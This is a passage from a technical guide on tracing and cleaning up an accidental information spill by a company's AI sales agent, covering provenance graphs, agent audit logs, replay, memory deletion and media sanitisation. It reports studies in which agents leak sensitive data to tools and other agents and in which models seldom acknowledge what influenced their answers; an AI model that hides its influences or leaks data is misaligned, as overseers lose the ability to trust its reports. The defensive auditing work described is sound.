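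| 15:30 | The sales staff get a new agent with an empty memory and access only to customer records. |
| 16:30 | A colleague searches for the briefing from an ordinary sales account. The chat service's search page still shows its first two lines, so the administrator removes the search entry. |
| 17:30 | The formal team meets, with the owner, the security officer, the engineer and a lawyer. |
| Wednesday, 08:30 | The colleague repeats the search and finds nothing. The engineer confirms that the overnight jobs skipped the affected data. |

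The officer waits until Wednesday morning to declare the spill contained inside the company, because a forgotten overnight job could have copied the summary again. The officer still has to deal with the model provider's records and any copies the 41 readers may have made.

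## Tracing where the spilled information went

By the time the formal team meets on Tuesday afternoon, it has found a memory entry and a briefing. It doesn't yet know what else the agent wrote after opening the memo, or whether other agents have used any of it.

In Instruction 1001, the Committee on National Security Systems requires such a team to answer at least fifteen questions. The table groups all fifteen by the records the team would use to answer them in an agent spill.

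| What the team has to establish | Records that answer it | Without those records |
|---|---|---|
| When the spill happened and what caused it | The session log and the account's permissions at the time | The file server may give the time, but not the session or the reason |
| What information spilled, its level and compartment, and whether that marking was right | The file server's record of the exact file and version; the owner judges the rest | The owner has to assume that the most sensitive version spilled |
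| Where the information started, what route it took, where it is now, and which systems it affected | The context behind each output, every tool call, and every memory entry written or loaded | The team knows only about copies that happen to turn up |
| Who had access to it | Permissions and reading records for every place it reached | The team has to count everyone who could have opened it |
| Who was responsible, and how the team identified them | The user's request, the agent's identity, approvals, and changes to permissions | The team may get no further than a shared service account |
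| How responders contained it, whether it is evidence, and whether further inquiry would add to the damage | The responders' own notes and judgement | The team can't show what it did or why |

The instruction lists web, mail and file servers as examples of routes the information may have taken. These servers usually keep logs, so a team can often reconstruct the path of an email spill even if nobody prepared for one. But there is no record of what was in an agent's context unless the agent's software saves one.

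A log can also be useless for tracing a spill if it omits key details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits the query and the data returned. It also shows that one missing field can make a question impossible to answer from the log, however many events the log contains. If the sales agent's log leaves out recipients, nobody can tell from it whether the briefing went to the nine or to the 60.

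### Following the information from reply to reply

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) studies how to delete something a user has told a chatbot. Deleting a fact completely requires finding everywhere it went, so the paper's method also works for tracing a spill. The method uses a provenance graph, a record of which inputs went into which outputs.

Her rule is deliberately cautious. A message taints every reply that the model wrote with that message in its context, even if the reply shows no sign of it. Each tainted reply then taints the later replies that had it in their context. The dependence set of a message m contains m and everything it has tainted:

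Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r₁) ∪ Dep(r₂) ∪ … ∪ Dep(rₖ)

Here, r₁ to rₖ are all the replies that the model wrote with m in its context. Software finds them by starting at m and following the links forward until none are left.

In Ohrimenko's main example, the user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model acknowledges this in message 2. The user then asks questions in messages 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the software selects only relevant messages for each reply:

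| Reply | Messages in its context |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 |

The dependence set is Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. Deleting only the messages that match "I live in Paris" would remove messages 1 and 2, but a reader could still work out the city from 4 and 8. Reply 6 can stay because its context contained only message 5.

Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't solve the problem. In a second version, the model sees only the last five messages, so message 1 is no longer in the context when it writes reply 8, but reply 4 is still there and carries the location forward. An agent that compacts its context can also carry information forward, because a summary of the memo may remain after the memo's text disappears.

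Ohrimenko demonstrated the problem on three commercial chatbots in August 2026. The user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT used it in the next exchange. With Copilot, the user also removed the fact from "Saved memories", and Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain it. The fact was still in the chat history, and Copilot referred to it again. With Gemini, the user deleted the messages that named Paris but left answers about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the preferred city. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

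Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, keeps a provenance graph and gives the model at most five relevant past messages for each reply. In one test, simulated users each shared ten personal facts and later asked the system to forget one. Before the request, DeLLM answered every question about the facts correctly. Afterwards, it correctly answered 2.5% of questions about the forgotten fact, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models with no memory. Models with ordinary memory still answered at least 96% correctly. DeLLM also answered every question about the other facts.

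The smaller context lowered accuracy on questions about long conversations between people. DeLLM was 79% accurate with one model, compared with 84% when that model received the whole conversation, and 69% accurate with another, compared with 76%. On a set of longer facts about invented authors, DeLLM did better than the models that received everything. Both models were small and neither used tools, so the results are better evidence for the method than for how well it would perform in a company's agents.

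### The sales session under this rule

Ohrimenko leaves tool calls to future work, but the rule extends to them fairly naturally. A tool call is model output, and its result is a new item in the context. The sales agent's software supplies the whole session at every turn, so all nine outputs from turn 32 to turn 40 are suspect. The table gives invented details for some of these turns.

| Turn | What the agent does | Status |
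|---|---|---|
| 30 | Answers a question from customer records | Clear |
| 31 | Asks for the memo and receives its text | The request is clear; the text is the source of the spill |
| 32 | Searches for contracts in one region | The search is suspect, because the memo may have suggested the region |
| 33 | Saves a summary to memory | Suspect |
| 34 | Opens the price list | The request is suspect; the price list itself is clear |
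| 35 | Posts the briefing | Suspect |
| 36–40 | Answers questions about delivery dates and discounts | Suspect, although no answer mentions the memo |

Most of the answers at turns 36 to 40 are probably harmless, but the graph can't confirm this because it records what information was available to the model, not what the model used. The graph narrows the search to nine outputs, which an authorised reader then has to judge.

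Tracing should start with whatever left the session, including the text of tool calls. In a sample of tests reported in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. If the search at turn 32 went to an outside service, that service may have a record of the region.

The graph also has to cover other sessions. Suppose one of the three sessions the engineer suspended had loaded the turn-33 summary at 11:20 and then written quotes to four customers. Those quotes join the dependence set, even though that session never opened the memo. The other two sessions are clear if the log shows they never loaded the summary or anything derived from it. If the log shows only that the sessions had access to the shared memory, all three remain suspect.

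Ohrimenko mentions looser rules, such as counting only replies that had the original message directly in their context. That would shorten the list but miss the four quotes. A company should trace with the strict rule first, and can loosen it when deciding what to delete.

No graph records what people do with the information. If one of the 41 salespeople who opened the briefing types its advice into a new email, the software treats it as an ordinary message from a person. The team has to ask all 41 what they passed on.

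### Searching for the text or asking the model

Searching is quicker than building a graph and can find copies that no log covers. But it misses too much for the team to clear an output just because a search found nothing. About four in five of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified by type were rephrasings, such as saying that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the exact figure.

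A search by meaning finds more reworded copies but also flags more messages that don't contain the spilled information. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a system that deleted every message similar enough to the user's request. When that system deleted enough to remove the unwanted facts as thoroughly as DeLLM did, its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%. In the sales team's records, an equally loose search could flag almost every message about contracts.

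Software can trace spilled information by combining several kinds of evidence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs a provenance graph from an agent's logs and then looks for copied wording and similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to assess whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source. NeuroTaint detected 187 of 200 cases in which information had spread, and raised 16 false alarms in 200 cases in which it hadn't. It detected all 60 cases that depended on exact or partly copied text, but missed 10 of the 85 that depended mainly on similar meaning.

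Cai and colleagues designed these cases, mostly around material planted by attackers, so the error rates may differ for an accidental spill. In the final check, a model predicts what the agent would have done without the memo. Replay, which re-runs the later steps without it, would test this more directly. NeuroTaint is a reasonable way to decide which suspect outputs to read first, but with 13 misses in 200, it isn't reliable enough to justify releasing any of them unread.

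Asking the agent what it used is worse. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged a user's suggestion when it had changed their answers. Nine of eleven leading models did so in only 1% to 31% of those cases. Asking the sales agent would also send the memo through the model again and create another suspect output.

### Spread between agents

A team that reads only final answers will miss much of the spread between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, with one agent coordinating another. Sensitive information that the task didn't require appeared in messages between the agents in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in the final answer in 27.2%. In 41.7% of all runs, such information appeared in the messages or memory but none appeared in the final answer.

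The models are old, and the count is strict because it includes unnecessary sharing between two agents working for the same user. A smaller test on four common agent frameworks, without attackers, found such information in 28% to 35% of runs. The rate therefore depends heavily on the set-up, but in every case the team would have to read the internal messages.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studied agent systems that several employees share. Memory helped the agents avoid using unsuitable information in a task, but it also leaked more information to users who shouldn't have had it. Agents were more likely to pass on unsuitable information if it looked relevant to the task. After the acquisition spill, the team should therefore look first at sessions about contracts in the affected region.

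One user's information can reach another through the way software retrieves memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened because a search across pooled memories returned other users' entries. Keeping separate stores or checking each entry's owner prevented this. A record of the entries each search returned to the agent is more useful for tracing a spill than a list of everything in the store, which would make every session suspect.

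When one agent delegates work to another, the investigator needs a link between their logs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains how to find these links in OpenClaw, where the call that starts a sub-agent contains the sub-agent's instructions and session identifier. Some scheduled jobs run in separate sessions, so an investigator who reads only the main transcript can miss them. If the agents belong to different teams, someone also has to keep the identifiers consistent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

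### When part of the record is missing

A few missing links in a provenance graph can leave many affected items undetected, because one missing link can hide everything that follows it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that withdraws everything derived from a changed or deleted source before repairing any of it. With a complete graph, no affected items stayed in use, but 17.7% did when 1% of the links were missing, and 61.8% did when 5% were missing. Six existing memory systems that don't withdraw derived items left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in use.

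If links are missing, the team can use timestamps instead and extend the cautious rule from containment to other sessions. If the agent saved the turn-33 summary at 10:14, any session that might have loaded it is suspect from then on, even without proof that it did. The team can release outputs once better evidence shows they are harmless.

Other systems may fill some of the gaps. The file server records which account opened the memo, and the mail system records where messages went. The model provider may still have the requests, if the company asked it in time to preserve them. The team can also search for distinctive facts, such as the target's name, the price or the region. Each copy the team finds becomes another starting point for the graph.

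Nian and colleagues describe a method for when the ordinary logs are gone. Their software puts a faint statistical pattern into each agent's text as the agent writes it, and an investigator with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. It assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The company has to install the software before the spill, and the method doesn't show whether the agent that wrote the text had read the memo.

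The team will be unable to answer some questions, and should mark these "unknown" in its report and name the missing record. If nobody recorded which sessions loaded the summary, for example, a finding of "no evidence of further spread" means little.

### What to record beforehand

An agent's software should record at least the following:

- The session, the user, the agent, and any other agent that gave it the task.
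- For each output, the time and the identifiers of everything in the context.
- For each tool call, the full request, including recipients, and an identifier for the result.
- Each memory entry that the agent wrote or loaded, and the sources of each new entry.
- Each summary that replaced part of the context, and what it replaced.
- The permissions in force and any approval that a person gave.

The recipients of spilled data are easy to overlook. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that AIMS, a draft from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, doesn't include them in its minimum required fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording what later used each tool's result. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the data's destination and labels, so that an investigator can trace the data without re-running the session.

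Sources disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. The Singapore document recommends logging it, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves it out, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. Leaving it out is the better default for tracing spills, because the team needs to know what was in the context, and a model's account of what influenced it is unreliable.

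Recording all this needn't slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks each tool call and writes a signed record of it. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes are detectable. The fingerprints don't reveal events that were never logged, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. If the file server shows 50 files opened in a day and the agent's log shows 48, the log is missing two.

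Storing the logs is harder, because a log detailed enough to trace the memo may contain a copy of it. In a sample by El Yagoubi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put protected information in the logs in 85% of scenarios and sent such information to outside tools in 74%. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive inputs and suggests encrypting selected fields. Full redaction would protect the memo but stop the owner from checking what the agent sent.

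A company can split the log in two. The first part is an index of times, identifiers, links and recipients, which engineers can use to trace a spill without reading any content. The second holds the text in encrypted storage, readable only by people allowed to read the source. The index should identify files by random numbers, not titles. Even a fingerprint (hash) of a short text is risky, because someone could compute the fingerprints of likely company names and look for a match.

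*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting access and retention according to what each role needs. With a split log, the company could keep the index for a year and delete the text after a month, which also leaves less to clean after a spill. If somebody discovers the sales agent's briefing in the third month, the team can still find everything that depended on it, but will have to treat all of that material as suspect unless copies of the messages exist elsewhere.

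## Cleaning a running session and an agent's memory

The formal team has to clean the memory that the company's sales agents share and one suspended agent session. The memory still holds the turn-33 summary and anything later sessions made from it. The suspended session loaded the summary at 11:20, and the salesperson who was using that session to write quotes wants it back.

The sales agent's own session ended at 10:19, so nobody needs to repair it, but it is a convenient case for comparing the methods. Suppose somebody had noticed the spill just after turn 40, while the salesperson still wanted to carry on. An engineer could have:

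- deleted the summary from memory;
- told the agent to forget the memo;
- removed the memo's text from the context, which is called source redaction;
- removed the memo and everything the agent made from it;
- re-run turns 31 to 40 without the memo (replay);
- re-run all 40 turns without the memo, a full reset.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested all six in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. Only replay and the full reset left the agent as it would have been without the spill.

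### What counts as clean

A disk is clean when nobody can recover the file. An agent needs a stricter test because it can act on information after the original text has been deleted. Yao and colleagues count a session as clean only if the agent behaves as if it had never seen the material, while keeping everything else it received.

They describe a session as a series of steps:

state after turn t = F(state after turn t − 1, input at turn t)

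The inputs come from outside, such as a user's message or a file's contents, and F is the model together with its surrounding software. We can then compare the real session with an imagined one in which the memo's text never arrived at turn 31.

Both sessions start in the same state and receive the same inputs for 30 turns, so they are identical up to that point and the engineer can keep those turns. From turn 31 onwards, each state depends on the one before, so the memo's influence can carry through to the end. As with Ohrimenko's dependence sets, the engineer has to treat everything from turn 31 onwards as affected, even an answer that looks harmless.

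The software therefore has to rebuild every state after turn 30. If a session has T turns and the material enters at turn τ (the Greek letter tau), the number of steps is:

T − τ + 1 = 40 − 31 + 1 = 10

Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can reach the clean result in fewer steps than replay. The clean session's later states aren't stored anywhere, so each must be computed from the one before. If the agent had read the memo at turn 3, replay would take 38 steps, only two fewer than a full reset.

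### How the six methods performed

Yao and colleagues built 280 simulated sessions from three existing test suites. In 100 sessions the agent received a personal fact from its memory, in 100 it received an identifier from a tool, and the other 80 were AgentDojo tasks. The agent used the material in an answer and, in some sessions, in a summary or plan. After the clean-up, the researchers gave the agent a new task and checked whether the material appeared in its answer, tool requests or saved notes.

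The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The table gives the range across the three suites for leaks and averages for the other columns. The third column measures how far the agent's tool use differed from that of an agent that had never seen the material. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Method | Sessions that leaked | Difference from a clean agent | Tokens recomputed |
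|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Instruct the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Redact the source | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove all derived copies | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |
| Full reset | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect because the running session already contained the fact. In the sales agent's case, deleting the turn-33 summary would still leave the memo in the context.

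Removing all derived copies stopped the leaks but also left the agent without a summary or a plan. An agent that had never seen the restricted material would still have written both. Their loss may be acceptable if the session is nearly finished, but an agent halfway through a long job could repeat work or skip a step.

Yao and colleagues also tested FIDES-style flow control. It blocked restricted identifiers in tool requests, but 92% to 100% of sessions still leaked through ordinary text. A stricter version could have blocked that text too, but the material would have stayed in the session. Adding replay brought the leaks to zero, so a company may want replay to clean up the spill and flow control to prevent another.

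### Telling the agent to forget

An agent told to forget material can still reveal it. The instruction looked fairly effective in the first test and appeared perfect on the AgentDojo tasks, but those tasks never gave the agent a reason to mention the material. The researchers then took 30 sessions from each suite and tried six ways of getting the material out, such as asking for it directly or asking the agent to list what it knew. The agent revealed it at least once in every session. Asking "what were you told to forget?" was enough in 87% to 100% of sessions.

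Newer models also fail often. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two of them long conversations in which a user asked the assistant to forget certain facts. GPT-5.6-Luna treated the facts as forgotten in 26.8% of test questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 53.6%. The scoring is slightly harsh, because a model generally gets no credit for forgetting something it couldn't recall before the request. DeepSeek scored higher on forgetting but answered only 46% of questions about unrelated facts correctly. In most of those failures, it said that it didn't have the information.

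Telling a model to ignore information can even draw its attention to that information. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to report the latest value of something that had changed many times. Telling them to disregard earlier values hardly helped, and their wrong answers clustered among the values that appeared near that instruction.

### Removing the memo's text

Source redaction fails because the agent has usually put the material into its own words by the time the source is redacted. Yao and colleagues tested this without searching for particular words. They had a user rule out one of two similar service providers and later withdraw that preference. An agent that had never seen the preference chose the provider the user had not ruled out 32% of the time. After source redaction, the agent chose that provider 80% of the time, although it never mentioned the reason. The figure was 100%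 with no clean-up, after deletion, and after an instruction to forget.

The sales agent could similarly go on recommending short contracts in one region without ever mentioning an acquisition.

Removing words works better when the exact text is known and the removal reaches every copy. In one version of the provider test, the researchers redacted the whole transcript, including the agent's own summary, and added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words. The agent then behaved almost normally. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for random codes planted in an agent's memory. When the original message was deleted but the summary was left unchanged, the code could still be recovered from the summary in about 20% of cases. Rewriting, emptying or redacting the summary as well reduced this to zero.

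A leaked password is therefore a good candidate for redaction, and the company can change it to make any missed copies useless. The acquisition plan is a poor candidate because the agent can express it in many ways, and the company can't make old copies harmless by changing the plan.

An engineer who runs the model in-house might try to delete only the memo's part of the cached computation. Yao and colleagues found that the memo's content still leaked in 13% to 93% of sessions, depending on the suite. The agent's actions also differed more from a clean agent's than when the memo was left in place. The model had computed the cached values for later text with the memo in its context, so those values could contain some of the memo's content.

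*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports evidence of this effect in larger models too. In its tests, a text gave one value, such as the day of a meeting, and then explicitly corrected it. The old value still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. In six models, blocking the answer's direct access to the old statement didn't remove the influence, because the models had already carried it into their processing of the text that followed.

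### How replay works

Replay keeps the first 30 turns of the sales session and rebuilds the rest in five steps:

1. The software uses the provenance graph to find where the memo first entered the session.
2. It goes back to a checkpoint before that point. The cached computation for the first 30 turns is still valid, because a model calculates it from earlier text and never from later text.
3. It supplies the recorded inputs again, leaving out the memo.
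4. When the agent uses a tool, the software returns the recorded result or runs the tool on a saved copy of the data. It only simulates actions with outside effects, so a message doesn't go out twice.
5. The model writes new answers, summaries and plans.

An engineer can remove the memo by its file identifier without reading it. In the tests, the checkpoints took up at most 4.4 kilobytes because they contained only pointers and settings, not a full copy of the state each time. If the model runs at an outside provider, the company can't edit the provider's cache, but it can resend the first 30 turns and continue from there.

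Replay leaked nothing under any of the six probes, and in the provider test the agent behaved exactly like one that had never seen the preference. When the researchers held the model's random choices constant, replay and a full reset produced identical text in all 450 comparisons. When the random choices varied, the tests detected no difference in behaviour. There may still be one, but the same tests detected a difference when the researchers redacted the transcript instead.

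The saving from 1,235 tokens to 133 would probably be smaller in a real session. Many model services already reuse cached computation for an unchanged opening, and with this feature a full reset took only 202 tokens. The rest of the saving came from copying half of the later turns instead of having the model write them again. This was possible because those turns had nothing to do with the restricted material and the test software had information identifying them. That information is usually missing in a real session, so replay should take about as many tokens as a full reset with a cached opening.

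The main findings also held for two other models with 7 billion parameters, but larger models may respond differently to an instruction or a redaction. The argument for replay depends less on model size, because the memo can continue to influence any model that reads its whole context.

### What replay needs and what it can't undo

Replay works only if the company recorded every input after the spill. A log that lists the files the agent opened but omits their contents is enough only if the same versions still exist. The agent may also act differently without the memo. At turn 32 it searched for contracts in one region, perhaps because of the memo, and in the replay it might search a different region. The log would contain no result for that search, so the software would have to run it on a copy of the contract records from that morning, or use today's records and accept a less exact result.

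The provenance also has to be complete. If the agent had loaded an earlier note about the acquisition at turn 12, going back to turn 30 would leave that note in the context, so the replay would start contaminated.

People's messages are harder to handle than files. Yao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every later input would have been the same without the spill, which they acknowledge may not be true of what people type. If the salesperson had replied to the briefing by asking which customers the advice affected, replaying that message would put part of the plan back into the session. Someone allowed to read the memo would have to check each message the salesperson sent after turn 31 and remove any that reflected the memo.

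Returning to an earlier state can also restore old permissions. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines whether security-relevant facts, such as an agent's authority to do something, still hold after the agent returns to a checkpoint. The sales agent still had the over-broad service account at turn 30, so the engineer has to narrow its access before starting the replay.

Replay can't undo the post at turn 35. It can produce a version of the briefing without the memo's content, which the company can post, but 41 people have already opened the original. Replay also can't recall the quotes that the 11:20 session sent to four customers, and it doesn't change a model that somebody has already trained on the session.

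Other records may still reveal the secret. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted messages that disclosed a secret, along with everything derived from them. In 85% to 99% of cases, a model could still work out the secret from the remaining records. The researchers had deliberately written those records to point to the secret, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice. They still show that, even after a perfect replay, an agent whose account can open flight bookings and invoices may be able to infer the acquisition from them.

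### Deleting from shared memory

Asking an agent to remove the summary from shared memory is unreliable too. Xie and colleagues also tested six memory systems with up to three models each. A system passed a request only if it forgot everything the user had asked it to forget, resisted attempts to extract that information, remembered unrelated facts and could still learn new ones. No combination of system and model passed more than 1.5% of the 135 requests.

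In most of the systems, the request never led to a deletion. One stored the request as another message. LangMem did delete things, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted facts nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. An engineer should therefore delete entries by their identifiers rather than rely on the agent to interpret a request.

A product's "forget" function is also worth checking, because it may not erase the data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that many systems only make old memories less likely to come up, so the right question can still retrieve them. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that the delete function in mem0, a popular memory program, copied the old text into a history file.

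Deleting the turn-33 summary properly still leaves whatever later sessions made from it. Suppose the memory software compiled a midday digest for the sales agents from that summary and twelve ordinary entries. The digest has to be deleted too, although most of its content is harmless.

### Rebuilding the useful parts

Zhao and colleagues designed MemoRepair for this problem. It withdraws everything derived from the deleted source, then identifies which items it can rebuild from the remaining sources. In the example, it could rewrite the digest from the twelve ordinary entries, but the summary of the memo would stay deleted because its source was gone.

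Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so MemoRepair chooses the set of items with the highest score:

score = total value of the rebuilt items − λ × their total cost

The company sets λ (lambda), and a higher value means fewer repairs. If a weekly report draws on the midday digest, MemoRepair can rebuild the report only if it rebuilds the digest first. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard method from graph theory finds the exact best choice of repairs under this constraint.

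Finally, each rebuilt item has to pass a full set of checks before agents can use it. Checking only the format would have approved 88.6% of the items that should have been rejected, and testing only on tasks would have approved 29.8%. The full set approved none of them. Withdrawing the affected items before repairing them was just as important. Skipping that step cut repair time by about half but left every affected item available in the meantime.

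MemoRepair recovered 91% to 94% as many items as attempting every repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But those figures cover corrections and software changes as well as deletions, and cleaning up a spill requires deleting data. After deletions, MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the items it had some way to repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. Attempting every repair restored only 24.6% and 5.5%, because many items couldn't exist without the deleted source.

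Rebuilding also made little difference to Zhao and colleagues' measure of lost usefulness. In the first benchmark, the score fell by 1.96 points when they withdrew the affected items and rebuilt nothing, and by 1.60 points when they used MemoRepair. They calculated this score from missing and outdated items, so it doesn't directly measure how well an agent works. Still, the small difference suggests that after a spill a company should withdraw all affected items quickly and rebuild only what people miss.

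How much there is to withdraw depends on how the memory software writes its summaries. Ameur and colleagues traced memories by the same cautious rule as Ohrimenko. If a memory draws on f messages and the company deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about:

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 messages has only a 37% chance. In tests where summaries of whole sessions also drew on earlier summaries, deleting 1% of messages removed 73% of these summaries. It removed only 3.8% of notes made from four messages at a time. The short notes also led to better answers in these tests, so they had no obvious drawback.

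Rebuilding worked much better here than in MemoRepair's deletion tests. With whole-session summaries, deleting 1% of messages halved a score for answer quality, from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the summaries from the surviving messages brought it back to 27.9. The score covered only questions whose evidence had survived, and the original messages were still available. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also describes using recorded sources to decide what to delete, then rebuilding. This left nothing recoverable, though only with simple summaries whose sources were fully known. A company that wants to rebuild its agents' memory therefore has to keep the ordinary messages for as long as it keeps the summaries made from them.

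Ameur and colleagues also built a way to delete derived memories without having to find them. Their software encrypts each memory with a key calculated from the keys of the memory's sources. Destroying the key for one message makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. To test this, they planted 71 secrets, deleted them and gave a simulated attacker every file and every remaining key. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and none when the software used linked keys. The company has to install such a system before the spill, and it can't erase text that has already left the encrypted store, such as the briefing.

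### Discard, go back or replay

Discarding the session is the best default. It doesn't require tracing where each piece of information came from, and a new agent with clean memory can usually redo the work from the original records. Before closing the session, the engineer should check that the restricted snapshot is complete and that closing won't save a final summary.

If the session contains work worth keeping, the choice depends on when that work happened and what the company recorded:

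| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody needs the unfinished work, or redoing it is quick | Discard the session |
| The valuable work came before the spill | Go back to the last clean turn and continue from there |
| The valuable work came after the spill, and the company has every later input | Replay |
| Nobody can establish when the material first entered | Discard the session, even if this is expensive |
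| People's later messages reflect the material | Go back to the last clean turn, unless an authorised person can remove those messages |

Going back without replaying the later messages is often enough. The salesperson in the 40-turn session would lose the last ten turns but keep the first 30, and could ask again about delivery dates and discounts. This takes a few minutes and avoids replaying messages the salesperson wrote after seeing the briefing.

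Replay makes more sense for a long job with little human involvement. Suppose an agent spends a night comparing 2,000 invoices with bank records, one invoice per step, and opens a restricted file at step 1,900. Replaying from there takes 101 steps instead of 2,000, and the company still has all the input files. If the agent made any payments after step 1,900, staff would have to review them separately.

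It makes sense to discard the suspended session from 11:20 because its quotes have already gone out, the customer records are still in the database, and the salesperson has probably typed several messages since the summary entered it. A new agent can redraft the four quotes, and someone allowed to read the memo can compare the new quotes with the originals to see whether the summary affected the prices or contract lengths.

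The engineer should delete the turn-33 summary and everything derived from it from the shared memory, then rebuild the midday digest if the sales team uses it. If the provenance has gaps, it is safer to restore the memory from a copy made before 10:12 and add back only the later entries that an authorised person has checked. The memory was blocked at 13:50, so there would be less than four hours of entries to check.

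## Cleaning logs, indexes, caches, provider copies and trained models

The agents' shared memory is now clean, but the acquisition memo is still in the session log. If the software recorded every request to the model in full, the log contains the memo ten times, once as the file server's result at turn 31 and once in each of the nine later requests. The model provider may have nine more copies. The search index may still hold an embedding of the turn-33 summary, and a model trained on the logs could learn part of the plan.

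Replay doesn't reach any of these copies. For some of them, the company can use government rules on sanitisation, the process of making data on a storage medium infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. These rules work well for logs, but they help less with a provider's records and very little with a trained model.

### The government's seven options

Instruction 1001 from the Committee on National Security Systems lists seven ways to clean up after a spill. The second column below adapts them to the copies of data an agent leaves behind.

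| Option in the instruction | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Delete the information with the operating system | Delete a log or index entry with the ordinary command |
| Relabel the medium and move it to a suitable environment | Mark the log as acquisition material and move it to storage that only approved readers can open |
| Remove the information by approved technical means, so that nobody can recover it | Destroy the encryption key for the affected log text |
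| Erase the operating system, programs and all data files | Wipe a search server and rebuild it from clean sources |
| Erase the partition tables and drive formats | Usually none in rented cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drive |
| Erase and sanitise the medium | Sanitise the drives of a server the company owns |
| Give up the medium | Discard a model trained on the log |

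The options generally become more drastic towards the end of the list, but relabelling comes after deletion even though it removes nothing. Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's pointer to a file, so the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them.

The choice of method depends on how far the spilled information's level and category differ from those approved for the system. It also depends on the owner's requirements, the cost, the effect on operations, how well the method works, and any existing agreement between the owner's organisation and the one that caused the spill.

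The gap is fairly small for the sales agent's log, because the company had approved the log storage for confidential information, just not for the acquisition compartment. Moving the affected entries to restricted storage closes it with little effort. Agreements hardly matter inside one company, but they are decisive with a model provider, because the contract determines what the provider has to delete.

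Sanitisation can usually wait while a system stays under the agency's control. If the agency needs to use the system again, the instruction allows it to overwrite the affected parts of a disk as a temporary measure. Sanitisation becomes compulsory once the medium leaves the agency's control.

A company can apply the same rule to a sealed log, but it works poorly for a search index that other agents use every minute. It also relies on someone remembering the spill when the equipment eventually leaves the company. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, cites a survey by Blancco, which sells data-erasure software, in which over 30% of enterprises had had a data leak in the previous year. A third of those leaks came from reused drives or devices that still contained data.

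Cloud storage can leave a company's control without anyone removing a physical drive. When an engineer deletes a virtual disk, the provider can assign the underlying hardware to another customer. The company should therefore record the spill against the virtual disk and block its deletion until someone has dealt with the contents.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US guidance on sanitising storage is Revision 2 of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced the 2014 edition. It drops most of the old instructions for particular devices and focuses on running a sanitisation programme. Organisations now choose techniques from the engineering standard IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency, or another standard they have approved.

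It keeps three methods:

- Clear replaces data in every area that an ordinary user can reach, or resets the device. It protects against someone using the device's normal interface.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and may leave the device usable.
- Destroy makes recovery infeasible in a laboratory and also leaves the medium unusable.

Connolly quotes the guidance as preferring purge to clear "when possible". Clear can miss data on a solid-state drive because the drive keeps spare storage that ordinary commands can't reach. Repeated overwriting doesn't reach that storage either, and Revision 2 advises against it. Physical destruction can fail too. The guidance recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because even small fragments of a modern drive can hold a lot of information.

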